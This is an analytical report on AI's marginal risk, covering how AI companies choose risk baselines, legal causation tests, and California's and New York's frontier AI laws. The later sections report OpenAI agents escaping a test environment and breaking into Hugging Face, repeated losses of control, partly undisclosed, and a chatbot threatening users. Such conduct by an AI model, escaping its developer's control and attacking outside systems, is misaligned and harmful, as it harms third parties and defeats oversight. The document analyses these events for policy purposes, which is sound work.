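Attackers can cause blackouts without AI. In December 2015, hackers broke into the computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. The argument that AI will make such attacks more frequent rests mostly on general evidence that AI speeds up finding and exploiting software flaws. That probably applies to electricity companies' software too, but we can't estimate from this evidence how many more blackouts to expect.

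Breaking into a computer is only part of causing a large blackout. An attacker who had silenced FirstEnergy's alarms on an ordinary day would probably have achieved little. To bring down the grid, they would also have had to disconnect several lines or wait for a day when lines were failing anyway. AI might help by watching for moments when a grid is weak. Attackers might also target the backup systems of data centres instead of the electricity companies, since so many of those systems are alike. These dangers are plausible, but neither blackout is evidence for them. A statement attributed to al-Qaeda claimed responsibility for the 2003 blackout, but the Task Force found no sign that any physical or digital attack had contributed.

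The evidence on AI in control rooms is weaker still, because it is mostly analogy. FirstEnergy's alarm program was ordinary software. It was dangerous because it failed while the screens still looked normal, and an AI system that advises operators could fail in the same way if it kept giving plausible answers. But FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting accurate data about the lines after the alarms stopped, and an AI system that examined the data independently might have noticed within minutes that lines were out of service. Faster control would also have helped in Spain, where staff could not connect the reactors in time, but automatic switches can do that without AI. ENTSO-E says the solutions to the problems its panel found are already technically feasible.

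So AI in the control room could raise or lower the risk, and nobody has good figures for either effect. Some precautions are worthwhile in any case. FirstEnergy had no alarm to tell its operators that the alarm system had stopped. Such a warning would protect against this kind of failure whether an ordinary bug, an intruder or a faulty AI system caused it.

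## When AI companies measure marginal risk, what do they compare with?

AI companies usually choose the baseline when they assess how much risk their own models add. The baseline can be a world without AI, the technology of some past year, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. This choice may determine whether a model looks dangerous or harmless.

Comparisons of this kind are older than AI. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) mention a European transport principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. In AI, the idea of marginal risk spread through a debate about open models, which anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much these models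 add to what people can already do with technology such as closed models and search engines. They concluded that the research at the time could not answer the question.

Companies have since applied the idea to their own leading models in safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum considers these frameworks most useful for risks that a new model makes worse, rather than cases where it only does what a search engine already did. Several companies also use competitors' models as a baseline when deciding how much protection their own models need.

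### Why a difference is easier to estimate

Williams and colleagues write that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. For example, the trial with 153 novices could compare people with and without AI even though nobody knew how many people want to start an epidemic.

This advantage applies mainly to ratios. If tests show that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 3%, the model multiplies the risk by 1.5 however often such attacks happen. But it adds one percentage point to the yearly risk if attacks happen once a year, and only a hundredth of a point if they happen once a century. The company therefore still needs a rough estimate of the absolute risk to know whether the increase is small.

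### One model, four answers

In an invented test, 21% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory task with the help of a new model. The company could report any of these results:

| Baseline | Success in the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only the internet | 5% | 16 points |
| The best models of 2023 | 8% | 13 points |
| The company's previous model | 18% | 3 points |
| A competitor's current model | 20% | 1 point |

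All four are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how much AI as a whole has helped novices, including the contribution of earlier models. The second measures nearly the same thing and is easier to repeat, because models from 2023 will not improve. The third measures the effect of an upgrade. The fourth comes closest to measuring what the company would achieve by withholding its model, assuming everyone it turned away would use the competitor's instead.

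Using a fixed year also has a drawback, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. If DNA companies start screening their orders, attackers will find it harder to succeed than they did in 2023, with or without a new model. The fair comparison is with 2023 models in today's world. An analyst who reuses the risk estimated in 2023 will attribute the effects of all other changes to AI.

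### Ten small steps

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen sort baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that companies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

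Suppose a disaster has a yearly chance of 2% without AI, and ten successive models each add one percentage point. The tenth model adds only one point to the risk with earlier models already available (the post-AI baseline), but the ten together add ten points to the pre-AI baseline, raising the risk to 12%. A company that approved any model adding less than two points to the post-AI baseline would approve all ten. If it instead set a limit of five points above the pre-AI baseline, it would reject the sixth.

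The accumulation is even harder to see when each increase is expressed as a percentage of the existing risk. The first model raises the risk from 2% to 3%, an increase of 50%, while the tenth raises it from 11% to 12%, an increase of only 9%. A rule against increases of more than 10% would therefore block the first model and allow the tenth, although both add one percentage point and the total risk is much higher when the tenth arrives.

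A company can also make each increase in risk smaller by releasing models more often. If it makes the same progress in twenty releases, each adds half a point and the total is still ten points. A limit on the increase per year would close this loophole for one company. But ten companies with a yearly limit of one point each could still add ten points in a year between them.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this accumulation "risk creep". Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That requires someone to decide what is unacceptable, which companies have mostly not done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and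 nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

### When the baseline is a competitor

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company using this comparison could weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

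The usual justification is that stronger safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. To establish this, a company would have to take three steps:

1. Show that the competitor's model has the dangerous ability. This is hard enough for a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them.
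2. Show that the competitor's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and two companies may achieve equal protection by different methods.
3. Show that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Competitive pressure encourages a company to overestimate its competitor's model at the first step and to underestimate its competitor's safeguards at the second. Either mistake will lead the company to conclude that it can relax.

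The third step depends on the kind of risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Suppose a popular model refuses to help 100 would-be attackers, and only 30 of them know about a less guarded model and can get it to work. If the popular model's owner lowers its safeguards to match, all 100 will get help, although help was "already available" to only 30 of them.

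Accidental harm grows with the number of users, because people can be harmed without seeking out a model with weak safeguards. If a poorly guarded chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each year, a competitor with 50 million users will harm 50 people a year. A company with 500 million users that adopts the same standard will harm another 500, regardless of what the competitor does.

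A new model may add to the risk of losing control of an AI system even if competitors' models already carry the same risk. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of loss of control, so that the second roughly doubles the total risk. They add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous. The argument that a model adds little risk because competitors offer similar ones is therefore strongest for misuse by people who can easily switch models, and much weaker for harms that a model could cause without an attacker.

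How long a competing model belongs in the baseline also depends on whether it is open or closed. The owner of a closed model can repair or withdraw it, so a company that treats it as a permanent part of the baseline may soon be wrong, whereas nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

### What the frameworks say now

Anthropic made the clearest change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026; the latest version took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the earlier policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because, it argues, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what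 it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

The earlier commitment already had exceptions. According to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

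Anthropic has added some checks on the use of marginal risk. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also do the following:

- compare its models and safeguards with its competitors';
- explain how the comparison affected its decision;
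- describe any benefits of continuing;
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

When the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that it considers the industry's risk unacceptable.

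Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to avoid those risks alone, but a government, or the companies acting together, could reduce them. For its threshold on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic instead uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Using both baselines seems sensible, because the older one helps to show whether a model is dangerous, while the comparison with competitors helps to show what holding it back would achieve.

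Anthropic also makes two promises about models that can automate AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a company would be most tempted to rely on marginal risk. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in such cases.

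OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and share information showing that it has.

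The last condition would stop companies from undercutting one another, but they could all still lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer's. If that developer blocks 80% of dangerous requests, a company that used to block 99% could satisfy this condition by blocking 81%, although it would still have to meet the other two. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The *Preparedness Framework* does not require a public announcement when they do this.

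OpenAI said it would develop its framework further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to rate Astra as OpenAI's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber ability. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep the section on marginal risk.

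OpenAI's actions in August are some evidence that a company can act on absolute risk. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the risks of developing and testing its own models, without comparing those risks with the risks from anyone else's models.

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept a provision allowing it to adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, since the April 2026 revision the company tracks some risks before they reach a critical level and has raised its security standard for misuse. ConductAtlas, which tracks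 changes in company policies, reports that Google DeepMind believes its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

The other three companies published frameworks in February 2025. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools, including open models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search. Those tools might or might not include other companies' models.

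Meta's test was the most demanding. It classed a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". This is the "but for" test, and it fails when a disaster has more than one sufficient cause. If two companies each had a model that was enough to make an attack possible, neither model would count as critical, because attackers could use the other one.

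### Three developers and one catastrophe

There is a good case for using marginal risk despite these problems. It stops people from blaming a model for information already available in libraries, and it focuses attention on what a decision would change. A company that ignored its competitors might spend heavily on a safeguard that attackers could avoid by switching models. It might even make the world less safe by withdrawing from a race that others would continue.

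Some critics reject the concept of marginal risk altogether. They see it as a respectable version of the excuse that everyone else is doing it, which people seldom accept from someone who endangers others' lives. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of releasing a pandemic virus, its conduct does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. But marginal risk does not excuse the first laboratory either. If the two risks are independent, closing it would lower the monthly chance of a release from 1.99% to 1%, almost as large a reduction as if it were the only laboratory.

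The critics also argue that there are only about three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is too much. This arithmetic works when the risks are small and independent, but when they are large, one developer's marginal risk can be a much smaller share of the total.

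Suppose each developer independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such system decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones later. Suppose also that the first system has a 90% chance of being misaligned and causing a catastrophe. With one developer, the risk is 80% of 90%, or 72%. With two, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 96%, and with three it is 99.2%.

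| Developers | Risk of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds little risk because one of the other two would probably have built such a system anyway. Since the three are identical, each can correctly say that its own withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.88 points, although there would be no risk if all three withdrew.

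The marginal figure of 2.88 percentage points describes only how much one company can change the risk while the others carry on. The people at risk still face the whole 89.28%, so a small marginal figure does not make the total acceptable. Even 2.88 points is small only in comparison with the rest of the risk, since a project that on its own had nearly a 3% chance of killing everyone would be extraordinarily dangerous.

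The example also supports part of the companies' case. If the third developer's system had a 50% chance of being safe, compared with 10% for the others, and each developer were equally likely to finish first, the total risk would be about 76%. That is still a terrible risk, but it is lower than the 86.4% if the third developer withdrew. Its participation would reduce the risk as long as its own system had more than about a 19% chance of being safe. So a careful developer can have a negative marginal risk, but only if it really is more careful than the others, which every developer is likely to believe about itself.

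Other assumptions would change the figures. If the 80% were the chance that such a system is possible at all, and every developer would build one if it were, the risk would be 72% with any number of developers, so the second and third would add nothing. On the other hand, a third developer might make everyone hurry. If that cut the chance of a safe system from 10% to 5%, the third developer would add 7.8 percentage points instead of 2.88.

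The risk falls most when developers act together. If all three developers waited until their systems had a 90% chance of being safe, the risk would fall to about 10%. If only one waited, and still had an equal chance of finishing first, the risk would be about 63%. A company that takes its competitors' plans as fixed will leave the option of waiting together out of its analysis. Anthropic believes its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if outside bodies governed all the relevant developers and decided whether their safety arguments were adequate.

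## How do laws decide whether AI contributed enough to a disaster?

Companies choose their own baselines when they compare models, but courts and legislatures can impose a standard. A court usually has to decide whether the defendant caused a disaster that has already happened. Newer AI laws specify which future risks a company must assess and report. These two approaches can give very different answers from the same facts. In the payment network example, an investigator could correctly report 92% for the AI trigger and a planner 18.7%.

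### Three tests in court

*Climate Change and Causation* (Minnerop and Otto, 2020) describes a two-stage approach that most legal systems share. A court first decides whether somebody's conduct was a factual cause of the harm. It then decides whether the law should treat that cause as relevant, which involves judgements about fairness. The three tests below belong to the first stage.

Under the "but for" test, the court asks whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. In 1966 a night watchman in London drank tea containing arsenic and went to a hospital, where the doctor on duty sent him away without examining him. He died a few hours later. The court found the hospital negligent but not liable, because he would almost certainly have died even with treatment. The test fails in cases of overdetermination. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed,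 neither fire counts as a cause under the test.

American courts developed the substantial factor test for such cases. In 1920 the Supreme Court of Minnesota heard a case in which a fire from a railway engine had merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The court approved a jury instruction that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. This test works for two fires, but it doesn't specify how large a factor has to be. If ten fires merge and each could have burned the house alone, jurors might reasonably disagree about whether a tenth of the flames is substantial.

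California's standard jury instruction also brings back the "but for" test by stating that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges are supposed to leave that statement out when two independent causes were both at work and each was enough to cause the harm.

Material contribution is a British test. A steelworker named Wardlaw developed lung disease from silica dust. His employer was to blame for dust from grinders with blocked extraction pipes, but not for dust from the hammers, because nobody then knew how to remove it. In 1956 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable because the grinders had contributed more than a negligible amount. Wardlaw did not have to prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust.

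That reasoning works for dust, which accumulates, but it helps less with harm that either happens or doesn't. In 1988 the House of Lords heard the case of a premature baby who had lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen. The oxygen could have blinded him, but so could several conditions he had. The judges refused to infer that the oxygen had contributed merely because it was a possible cause. A court would face much the same difficulty with an attacker who might have learned a method from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague.

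### When a cause only raises the odds

Climate litigation has addressed these problems most extensively, because nobody can say that one company's emissions produced a particular flood. Minnerop and Otto argue that the "but for" test is inadequate for such cases. They would count a factor as a cause if it raised the event's probability by a statistically significant amount. They also adopt the idea of a concurrent cause, which produces an effect together with other causes, from Rothman's work in epidemiology.

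One of their examples is the heatwave in Argentina in 2013 and 2014. According to a study they cite, human emissions made it five times as likely, and the European Union's emissions accounted for 37% of the increase. Some courts accept that a cause was probably necessary in a given case if it more than doubled the risk, because more than half of the risk is then attributable to it. Human emissions as a whole pass this test, at 80%. But the European Union's share of the total risk is only about 30%, so it would fail, and if every other emitter's share were also below half, they would all fail. Similarly, if ten AI developers together made a disaster five times as likely, in equal parts, each would account for only 8% of the risk and would fail the test.

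Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules to avoid this result. Minnerop and Otto cite *Fairchild*, a British case of 2002 in which the House of Lords acknowledged that the "but for" test "may be over-exclusionary". The workers had breathed asbestos at several firms and developed mesothelioma, a cancer, but medical science could not show whose fibres had caused it. The court decided it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk. It treated this as an exception that justice required, so the decision doesn't establish that raising a risk is always enough.

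Minnerop and Otto want a more systematic approach, so they add a third property, sustenance, to necessity and sufficiency. They take it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A factor has this property if it can maintain an effect when other parts of the situation change. If somebody had put out the other fire in Minnesota, the railway's fire would still have burned the property, so the railway's fire had sustenance even though it was not necessary. Sustenance describes merged fires well, but it is less obvious how it helps with an emitter too small to sustain anything alone.

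RWE, a German energy company, was such an emitter. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked it to pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, because it had produced about that share of the world's industrial emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016, and Minnerop and Otto use its decision to show what goes wrong when judges apply causal tests mechanically. The appeal court in Hamm reasoned differently in May 2025. It accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable, and dismissed the claim because the chance of a flood reaching Lliuya's house within 30 years was only about 1%, not because RWE's share of emissions was small.

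### What the new AI laws count

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts the heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and assess "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, also requires the model to have done one of three things:

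- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not define "materially". The word suggests a test closer to the material contribution test in Wardlaw than to the "but for" test, because a model can contribute to a disaster that would have happened without it. If courts read it that way, a developer could not escape the definition by showing that a rival's model would have done the same.

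Two of the law's exclusions concern causation. One covers information that a model outputs if the public can already get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. California in effect compares the model's output with what people could find without any foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a library or a website, but not to a competitor's chatbot. Several companies are less strict with themselves and allow comparison with competitors' models. People will probably argue over the phrase "substantially similar form", because a model might combine public facts scattered over a hundred papers into one clear set of instructions that exists nowhere else.

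The second exclusion is for harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If thieves used an ordinary hacking program to rob a bank and asked an AI model only to correct the spelling in their ransom note, the model's developer would have a good argument that the risk of such a robbery does not count.

New York's RAISE Act now uses almost the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that the state amended it in March 2026 to match California's law, and that the amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier bill was narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A model that raised the chance of an attack from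 1% to 3% could materially contribute to it without making it probable.

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps both of California's exclusions. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. This is sensible, since disasters usually have several causes, but the provision gives courts no rule for dividing responsibility among them. Under another clause, a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a collapse in AI companies' share prices would not meet the $1 billion threshold, however much investors lost.

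The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The code's description of cyberattack risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. To apply that phrase, a company has to decide how high the barriers were before. Unlike California's law, the code has no exclusion for public information, although a model that only repeats what anyone can find would not lower the barriers much.

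The AI Act has a looser standard for incidents that have already happened. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious damage to property or certain other harms. A loose standard makes sense for reporting because investigators seldom know in the first few days what caused a disaster.

### A flaw that was public for a year

A hypothetical case shows how much these words matter. A company handles payments for several hundred hospitals. Researchers published a flaw in one of its programs a year ago, along with a patch, but the company never installed the patch. A criminal with little skill uses an AI model to write an attack that shuts the company down and does $1.2 billion of damage to the hospitals' computers.

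Suppose the hospitals sue the AI developer. Experts testify that the criminal had a 70% chance of doing the same damage with attack programs already on the internet. The probability that the AI model was necessary is then 30%, so the claim fails the "but for" test on the balance of probabilities. The claim could also fail the substantial factor test, even though the criminal used the AI model for most of the attack. The criminal never used the other programs, so they did not operate as a second cause, and under California's usual instruction the jury would still have to consider whether the damage would have happened anyway.

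Whether material contribution applies depends on what the AI model did. If it only helped the attackers get into the company's network, the case resembles the baby's blindness, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. But if it also helped the attack spread from 20 hospitals to 300, it increased the damage just as the grinders added to the dust, and a court could reasonably hold the developer responsible for the added damage. The missing patch was also a necessary cause, and the hospitals could sue the payment company as well.

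The three AI texts give different answers again, and for two of them the answer depends on whether the criminal supervised the attack.

| Text | Words that set the threshold | Criminal directs each step | AI model attacks unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "materially contribute" | Probably outside the definition | Probably inside |
| RAISE Act | "materially contribute" | Probably outside the definition | Probably inside |
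| EU code | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | Inside if the model makes large, sophisticated attacks much easier | The same |

In California and New York, a cyberattack counts only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal approved each step, the attack would fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition, even if the damage and AI's contribution to it were just as large. If the criminal used a jailbreak, a lawyer might argue that the model had evaded its developer's control, although the criminal did the evading, not the model.

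If the model did act alone, the developer could point out that the flaw had been public for a year. This would help if the model had only repeated the published notice. It would help less if the model wrote an attack specific to this company's systems, and hardly at all if the model carried out the attack, since the exclusion covers only information. California's law would then require the developer to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York's would require a report within 72 hours. New York's law expressly gives victims no right to sue under it, so the hospitals would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

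Neither state's definition covers damage spread across many small attacks. If the same model helped 1,200 criminals do $1 million of damage each, the total would also be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. AI's clearest effect on cyber risk so far is on the number and speed of attacks, which these definitions are badly suited to capture.

Under the EU code, it doesn't matter whether the criminal supervised the model. It is harder to say whether breaking in through a year-old flaw counts as a sophisticated attack. But the flaw's age would not settle the matter, because the company has to assess what the model can do in general.

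### How much evidence before there is a rule?

Lawmakers also disagree about how much they need to know before they pass any such law. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published a report comparing AI models whose weights anyone can download with closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, so the government should monitor the risks and prepare to act.

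Two months later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) went further that December. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, which invests in AI companies, wants governments to depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI compared with earlier computer systems. He points out that decades of law already cover those systems. He also argues that earlier alarms proved exaggerated, since critics had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security.

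Casado uses "marginal risk" in an unusual sense, to mean a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change of policy. His example is the internet worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers. On this definition, AI that doubled the number of ransomware attacks might add no marginal risk, because ransomware already exists. Under the usual definition, a difference from a baseline, the whole increase would count. Casado's evidence is from 2024, before the break-ins of 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside companies during tests. Those break-ins look much more like a new class of risk, so his condition may now have been met for cyber security.

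*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado and argues in response that too high a standard of proof can prevent governments from getting the evidence they need. Companies hold much of that evidence and can choose what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some effects are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of a disaster that has never happened. The paper mentions the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose nine successful flights contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth.

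Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and fossil fuels. The comparison shows that an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but not that any particular call is wrong, and they warn against treating everyone who makes such calls as a single group. The argument about missing evidence is stronger. A government that waited for a statistically significant result from the trial with 153 novices would probably not have got one, even if AI had doubled the novices' odds of success.

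The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the two sides have different kinds of rules in mind. One group of researchers asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies are adopted. Casper and colleagues, who criticise that group, mainly want rules that make companies investigate and disclose risks. Banning a useful model does considerable harm if the fears turn out to be wrong. Requiring companies to publish test results does much less harm, and it produces the evidence that would justify or rule out a ban. It therefore seems reasonable to require less proof for a disclosure rule than for a ban.

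California took roughly this course. Newsom had asked three academics to lead a study of the subject, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that June. *The California Report* recommends that policymakers use predictions, simulations, tests by simulated attackers and historical cases as well as "observed harms", and that they adopt policies which generate more evidence. SB 53 followed three months later and cites the group's work in its opening findings. Most of the duties it imposes are to assess, publish and report.

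### California against OpenAI

No reported harm from the July attack on Hugging Face comes near SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a whole community shares.

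The state should be able to prove factual causation fairly easily, because the agents that broke in were OpenAI's own. The complaint focuses on foreseeability. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual safeguards removed, in an environment they could escape from. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

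If the state can prove them, those earlier signs are probably its best evidence. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also reports OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. Only the cases OpenAI knew about before the July attack can show what it should have foreseen. Later cases are relevant to whether the danger continues, and so to the orders the state wants.

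*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's spokesman's response that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. But it also helps the state, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every laboratory has identified it. Much may depend on when they identified it, and on whether the court asks if OpenAI could have foreseen this particular attack or just some kind of escape.

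The complaint also argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This places the duty on whoever creates the trigger, even where the victim's own weaknesses made the attack possible.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for every violation of the unfair competition law. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000. The orders would then matter far more to the company, unless the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Because the state mainly wants to prevent future harm, the court may never have to decide what share of the damage was due to AI. Florida's suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may come closer to that issue, since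 it includes claims for negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

The California case has barely begun. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported on 23 November that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had explained in his newsletter the day before why he filed it. His allegations remain unproven, and the two sides have yet to argue in court over what OpenAI should have foreseen.

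## Does blaming AI direct money to the wrong defences?

Governments, companies and foundations have limited money for preventing disasters, so an estimate of AI's share of a risk can affect which defences they buy. Even an accurate estimate can lead them to buy the wrong ones.

### A budget for the payment network

The hypothetical payment network is fragile in half of all years. Each year has a 2% chance of an AI trigger and an 8% chance of some other trigger. The yearly risk of disaster is 4.92%, and it would fall by 0.92 percentage points without AI. Suppose there is money for either a safeguard on AI models that would stop 80% of the AI triggers or repairs that would halve the time the network is fragile, but not both.

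| Measure | Cut in total risk | Cut in the risk attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on AI models | 0.74 points | 0.74 points |
| Repairs to the network | 2.46 points | 0.46 points |

The repairs prevent more than three times as many disasters as the safeguard. But a manager whose budget is only for reducing AI risk will look at the right-hand column and choose the safeguard. That column leaves out 2 points of the repairs' benefit, which come from preventing disasters in which AI would have played no part. The manager has done the arithmetic correctly and may be following instructions exactly.

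The choice also depends on cost. The repairs are better value for money if they cost less than about 3.3 times as much as the safeguard, but the manager of the AI budget will prefer them only if they cost less than about 0.6 times as much. Between those two prices, the manager will fund the safeguard even though the repairs are better value. If the safeguard costs $1 million and the repairs cost $5 million, the safeguard is better value and the manager will also prefer it.

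A rise in the number of AI triggers can have the same effect. The safeguard reduces the total risk as much as the repairs do when the yearly chance of an AI trigger reaches about 14.5%. At 30%, the safeguard reduces it by 11 percentage points and the repairs by 8.9. A funder who chose the repairs when AI triggers were rare would therefore have to check the rate again later.

### Terrorism grants before Hurricane Katrina

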